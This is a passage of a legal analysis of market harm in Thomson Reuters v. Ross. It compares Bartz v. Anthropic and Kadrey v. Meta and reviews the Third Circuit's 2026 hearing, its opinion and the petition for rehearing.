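Some of the examples are weaker evidence of a licensing market than they appear. The Phoenix Center includes Common Crawl in an industry that sells training data, but Common Crawl is a nonprofit that gives away its archive of web pages. It also includes Scale AI and Appen, whose main business has been supplying people to label data. That work is closer to what LegalEase did for Ross than to licensing copyrighted material. Aistars and colleagues include a grant for Free Law Project to explore AI tools, which isn't a sale of content.

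The closest comparison is a June 2025 partnership between LexisNexis, Westlaw's best-known rival, and Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers. It shows that a legal publisher will supply content to an AI company, but not necessarily for training. Aistars and colleagues describe the partnership as integrating legal content with Harvey's technology, and a tool can look up a document and show it to a user without training on it. They also cite Thomson Reuters's September 2025 partnership with Accenture and the software company Icertis on tools for managing contracts.

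The large payments are weak evidence of the price of a headnote. Reddit offers a huge supply of conversation useful for general-purpose language models, and Wiley's total covers many works. Headnotes are short and specialised, and their most likely buyers are companies that build legal-research tools. The deals also came after Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, so they are better evidence that a market was likely to develop than that one existed when Ross copied the headnotes.

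The reasons for a payment also matter. OpenAI's agreement with Reddit gives it access to Reddit's Data API, a channel through which software can collect posts, so part of what OpenAI gets is a reliable supply. Other developers may pay to avoid a lawsuit. If courts then treat those payments as proof that developers need licences, payments made because the law was unsettled will help to settle it, and the reasoning will again be circular, though the process will take longer.

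How much these gaps matter depends on who has the burden of proof. The Foundation for American Innovation says the copyright owner must prove a meaningful likelihood of harm, whereas Thomson Reuters and its supporters put the burden on Ross because fair use is Ross's defence. In *Cambridge University Press v. Patton* (2014), about a university that gave students digital excerpts from books, the Eleventh Circuit expected the publishers to produce evidence about licences for their own works, since they were likely to have it, but left the final burden on the university.

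That would be a sensible rule for training data. Thomson Reuters knows who has asked to license its headnotes and how it answered, and Ross mostly does not. A lack of evidence can count against an owner in the Third Circuit as well. In *ASTM v. UpCodes*, an April 2026 decision about building standards, the court found that the copying was likely fair use, and Sterne Kessler attributes the result to the owner's failure to prove that the copier had usurped its market.

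### Whether it matters that Thomson Reuters refused

Ross argued that a company with a policy against licensing to competitors cannot complain about lost licences. Thomson Reuters replied that copyright owners may decide whether and when to enter a market. It cited *Castle Rock v. Carol Publishing* (1998), about an unauthorised trivia book on the television comedy *Seinfeld*. The programme's owner had shown little interest in publishing such books, and the Second Circuit held that the law must respect that choice.

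Authors Alliance made a different point about refusals. In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court said that 2 Live Crew's unsuccessful request for permission did not count against them, because a fair use needs no permission. These positions are compatible, since a refusal neither makes a fair use unfair nor proves that no market exists.

Refusing to license does affect what the owner lost. If Thomson Reuters would not have sold Ross a training licence at any price, it would never have received the hypothetical $50,000. It lost the ability to keep its headnotes out of a competitor's product, and the financial damage would again come mainly from lost subscriptions. The refusal also narrows the potential market, because many of the companies most likely to want headnotes compete with Westlaw. Thomson Reuters could still sell to others or change its policy later, but it cannot easily claim lost fees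 from buyers it intends to turn away.

*Castle Rock* is also an imperfect guide because the owner in that case declined to make a kind of book, whereas Thomson Reuters declined to supply a rival. Ross argued that refusing to supply rivals would let Thomson Reuters use its headnotes to block future research tools. Thomson Reuters answered that Ross could have written its own questions. That is a good answer for headnotes, but it would be weaker if a developer could not replace the owner's material.

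## How other judges and the Third Circuit have ruled on the question

In June 2025, four months after Bibas's ruling, two federal judges in San Francisco held that authors could not count lost training licences as market harm. Both cases concerned generative AI trained on books, and both judges found the training transformative. The Third Circuit then faced the question in Ross's appeal. Ross's tool was not generative, and Bibas did not consider it transformative.

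### Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the company that makes the chatbot Claude. Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of printed books and downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. Judge William Alsup held that training on the books was fair use, but that keeping the pirated copies in a permanent library was not.

The authors claimed that training harmed them in two ways. First, they said Claude would help people produce a flood of competing books. Alsup compared this to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to competing books, and said copyright does not protect authors from that kind of competition. The authors also said they had lost fees in a developing market for training licences. Anthropic replied that the cost of negotiating so many licences would keep such a market from working.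 Alsup assumed that the market could develop, but held that it was "not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit".

On that reasoning, listing deals like those of Reddit and Wiley would not help a copyright owner. The deals show that a market exists, but Alsup objected that the market did not belong to the authors. He did count the sales they lost through the pirated library, where each download replaced a copy Anthropic could have bought. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. The court gave final approval in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026), so no appeals court reviewed Alsup's reasoning on training.

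Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* two days after *Bartz*. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Chhabria considered three kinds of harm. The first was that Llama might reproduce the books, but even prompts designed to extract them produced no more than about 50 words from any one book. The second was lost licence fees, which he excluded because counting them for a transformative use would make the analysis circular. He excluded them even though Meta had discussed licences with publishers before it turned to pirate libraries.

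The third was market dilution, in which a model produces so many new works that people buy fewer of the old ones, even though none copies an old one. Chhabria thought this would often defeat a fair use defence. He expected it to hurt ordinary romance and spy novels more than books by famous authors. He also rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren, because one person with a language model can produce countless works in very little time. But the authors had barely raised dilution and offered almost no evidence of it, so Meta won.

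Neither ruling conflicts with the result in Ross's case. Both judges excluded licence fees because the use was transformative, and Bibas had found that Ross's use was not. Alsup also agreed with Bibas that it is not transformative to use a competitor's system for finding court opinions to train a tool that does the same thing.

Chhabria and Alsup disagree about whether a product can cause the relevant kind of harm if it contains none of the original's expression. This matters for Ross because its users received only judicial opinions. Harm from such a product would count under Chhabria's theory of dilution, whereas Alsup's comparison suggests that it is ordinary competition. Ross was a simpler case than large numbers of AI-written novels, though, because a single company was asking Westlaw's customers to switch.

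### The hearing on June 11, 2026

The day before the Third Circuit heard the appeal, Jahner (2026) wrote in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that the judges' approach to market harm could indicate a lot about how the appeal would affect other AI cases. Judges L. Felipe Restrepo, Tamika Montgomery-Reeves and Emil Bove heard the appeal. The Third Circuit's transcript, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2026), shows that Restrepo interrupted Ross's lawyer, Mark Davies, to ask about factor four while Davies was still explaining how Ross had trained its model.

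Davies readily agreed that Ross competed with Westlaw. "It's a direct competitor, and that's great," he told Restrepo, because copyright law is not meant to prevent competition. He wanted the court to focus on what Ross did with the headnotes, but the judges kept asking about the finished product. Bove asked several times how Ross's tool would differ from Westlaw for a lawyer logging in, and complained of "a lot of dancing". Sterne Kessler read the questions as a sign that the panel doubted whether a system with the same end function as the original could be fair use.

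In his rebuttal, Davies compared Ross to Google in *Google v. Oracle*. The Supreme Court had treated Google's Android phones as part of a different and more advanced market than Oracle's Java software, and Davies argued that the same was true of Ross and Westlaw. The comparison is weak because Ross advertised to lawyers by asking them to choose between the two products, which customers can do only if both do much the same job.

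Bove also had doubts about Thomson Reuters's argument. When its lawyer, Dale Cendali, relied on the advertisement, Bove said that "the competition piece seems a little disconnected from the use". Bibas had left open the same question of causation, namely whether Ross won customers for reasons unrelated to the headnotes. Cendali answered that Ross had marketed its product as a substitute and had taken customers, and that "that alone is enough for us to win". When Restrepo asked for her best evidence of harm, she again cited the advertisement and the customers who switched, but did not say how many there were.

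Montgomery-Reeves raised a comparison with *Video Pipeline v. Buena Vista* (2003), a Third Circuit case. Video Pipeline had made short previews from Disney films and streamed them for online video retailers. Disney did not sell its trailers separately, but used them to attract people to its website, where they might buy other things. The court found that unauthorised previews could make the trailers less valuable for this purpose.

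*Video Pipeline* is a good answer to Ross's claim that nobody buys a headnote on its own. A headnote can be valuable because it attracts subscribers to Westlaw, just as a trailer attracts visitors to Disney's site. Davies replied that Video Pipeline had reproduced Disney's footage, whereas Ross's customers could not get Westlaw's headnotes through Ross. So the case helps explain why a headnote is valuable, but it does not show that Ross's tool took that value.

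Bove twice raised the market for training data himself. Davies said it did not exist, because only Ross had used headnotes for this kind of AI. He added that the headnotes were only part of the training material, since the program also had to learn from the memos' wrong answers. He argued that if Ross could owe damages for a market in a use it had invented, any copyright owner could say "Oh, I would have done that".

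Bove pointed to evidence that Thomson Reuters had been trying to do something similar, and Montgomery-Reeves asked whether WestSearch Plus, Westlaw's AI search feature, had been trained on headnotes. Davies said that Westlaw's system used headnotes only to find other headnotes and relied on a 2011 algorithm, whereas Ross used deep neural networks, the technology behind today's chatbots. Cendali said that Thomson Reuters had trained AI on its headnotes four years before Ross existed.

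Thomson Reuters's training of its own search tool on its headnotes is relevant to *Campbell*'s test, because the company is developing a product from them, even if it never sells a licence. But that training is not evidence that anyone would have paid a licence fee.

Ross had copied only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, and Davies also said that any other 0.08% would have worked as well. He used this to argue that Ross had taken little, but it is also relevant to the price of a licence. If he was right, no particular headnote was worth much to Ross, though a large and varied supply was plainly useful, and Westlaw could offer one.

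Both sides relied on *ASTM v. UpCodes*, which the Third Circuit had decided two months earlier. ASTM writes technical standards, some of which the International Building Code incorporates, and UpCodes had put them online. Law360's *3rd Circuit* (2026) reports that the court agreed with a trial judge that UpCodes's fair use defence was likely to succeed, and cited a 2023 ruling against ASTM by the federal appeals court in Washington.

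Davies opened by saying that *UpCodes* required the court to reverse Bibas. Cendali cited *UpCodes* for the rule that a defendant must establish a lack of market harm. On rebuttal, Bove asked Davies whether precedent put the burden on Ross, and Davies answered, "It's ours. Yes." He thereby gave up the argument Thomson Reuters had attributed to Ross, that the copyright owner bore the burden.

Davies still insisted that Thomson Reuters had to produce some evidence. He said only Westlaw knew its subscriber numbers, so "how on earth can we do that?" He read *UpCodes* as requiring concrete figures, and said the record showed some customers leaving Ross to return to Westlaw. The owner does have better information, but a defendant can demand the owner's records before trial, and Ross knew who its own customers were. *UpCodes* also involved standards that governments adopt as part of the law, and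 the public has a much stronger claim to read those than to have a rival train on headnotes.

Bove suggested separating the question of which markets count from the question of whether they were harmed, which would have improved Bibas's opinion. He thought the first was a legal question on which neither side had a burden, and that the burden applied only to the evidence of harm. Bibas had placed the burden on Ross for both. Under Bove's approach, a court would have to explain why training data is a market that copyright protects before it could hold a lack of evidence against Ross.

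Bibas had found that factors one and four favored Thomson Reuters and factors two and three favored Ross. Montgomery-Reeves asked who should win if the factors split that way. Davies said Ross should, because the test has several factors and *Google v. Oracle* began with factor two. Cendali said she knew of no case in which a defendant had won fair use with that split. A lawyer's recollection does not establish a rule, but Davies named no case to the contrary.

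### The Third Circuit's opinion

Ross presented the appeal as a case about the future of AI. Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports that Ross also pointed the court to a Justice Department statement while the appeal was pending, and that Thomson Reuters said the statement did not support fair use. In the panel's opinion of September 29, 2026, Montgomery-Reeves instead called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" about whether the headnotes were original and whether Ross had used them fairly. She observed that new technology is often at the forefront of copyright cases, and she cited *Whelan v. Jaslow* (1986), a dispute over software for dental laboratories, for the principle that old rules still apply.

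She gave her main reason for rejecting fair use in the introduction, where she wrote that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor by using them for a highly similar purpose". She combined factors one and four, much as Bibas had done, without saying which matters more. The word "aspired" resembles Bibas's finding that Ross "meant to compete". But her opinion has a stronger factual basis for harm, because she mentioned the law firms that switched to Ross, whereas he relied mostly on Ross's intention.

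Mills quotes the court as finding that licensing headnotes to train AI "is rapidly developing". According to Mills's article, the panel also noted that Thomson Reuters was training its own AI products on headnotes, and concluded that a lack of licences to other companies did not disprove a market for training data. The article is not fully reliable, since it appears to say that the Third Circuit affirmed *Bartz*, a California case that never came before that court. But its point about Thomson Reuters's own training matches the opinion, in which Montgomery-Reeves writes that headnotes were used to train WestSearch Plus.

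If Mills quotes the court correctly, the panel gave reasons where Bibas, who had called the market obvious, gave almost none. It would have relied on whether Thomson Reuters used its data itself, which Bibas had held did not matter. It would also have answered Davies's claim that the market did not exist, because a potential market needs no past sales. But its reasoning would still be open to the circularity objection if developers were buying licences mainly to avoid lawsuits.

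Mills goes too far in concluding that AI training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. In her introduction, Montgomery-Reeves based the holding on direct competition and a similar purpose. A developer could face a growing licensing market without competing directly with the copyright owner or using the work for a similar purpose. That developer could still argue, as Anthropic and Meta did successfully, that an owner has no right to fees for a transformative use. Trial judges in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania must follow the Third Circuit, but its ruling on Ross does not settle that argument.

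Bibas had also found the Key Number System original, and one of the questions he sent to the appeals court covered it. The panel did not address the system because Ross had not challenged its originality in its briefs. The omission makes little difference to market harm, since the infringement finding concerned only headnotes.

The panel, like Bibas, distinguished Ross's tool from generative AI. Montgomery-Reeves noted that the tool was not generative. Davies had tried to weaken that distinction at the hearing, saying that "generative" had no technical meaning and that Ross could have made its tool write answers. Montgomery-Reeves replied, "But you don't," and contrasted the tool with ChatGPT, which can draft a legal brief.

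The distinction could help either side in later cases. A model that writes new text has a better claim to be transformative, which helped Anthropic and Meta under factor one. But its output can also compete with the works it was trained on in ways that a search engine's cannot, which was Chhabria's concern about dilution. The Third Circuit's ruling gives his concern some indirect support, because the court ruled against a company whose product showed customers none of the copied text.

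### Reactions and the petition for rehearing

Authors Alliance, which had supported Ross, objected within days. Its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), by Dave Hansen, argues that the court did "a disservice to fair use" and misapplied the merger doctrine. That doctrine denies copyright to the wording of an idea that people can express in only a few ways, because protecting the words would give the owner control of the idea.

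Merger also affects factor four. If there are only a few ways to state a point of law in one sentence, a headnote may contain nothing that Thomson Reuters could license, and a lost fee for it would not count. The argument is strongest for headnotes that nearly repeat the court's words. It is weaker for the 2,243 headnotes in the appeal because their wording differed from the opinions, so the judge and the editor had already found two ways to make the same point. Bove noticed some editorial choice even in an example from Ross's reply brief, where the editor had picked three sentences from a paragraph and condensed them.

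The Copyright Alliance drew the opposite lesson in Kevin Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Some worry is justified, since a developer can no longer assume that it is safe because its users never see the training material. But the panel was ruling on a direct competitor, and most companies that train chatbots on novels do not sell novels. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect parties in other AI cases to test the ruling's reach almost immediately.

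Ross's petition for a rehearing was originally due on October 13. Ross asked for three more weeks, stressing that no appeals court had ruled on fair use in AI training before, PayAuthors reported. Thomson Reuters did not oppose the extension. Law360 quoted Ross's complaint that the panel asked the wrong questions. That complaint fits Davies's position at the hearing, where he wanted the judges to examine the use of the headnotes, but they asked about the product Ross had built.

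Appeals courts rarely grant such petitions, and generally do so only when a ruling conflicts with earlier decisions or raises an exceptionally important question. Ross has a better argument on importance than on conflict, because the works in *UpCodes* were so different. Bibas is a member of the Third Circuit, but federal law bars him from hearing an appeal from his own decision. The petition still appeared to be pending in early December 2026.
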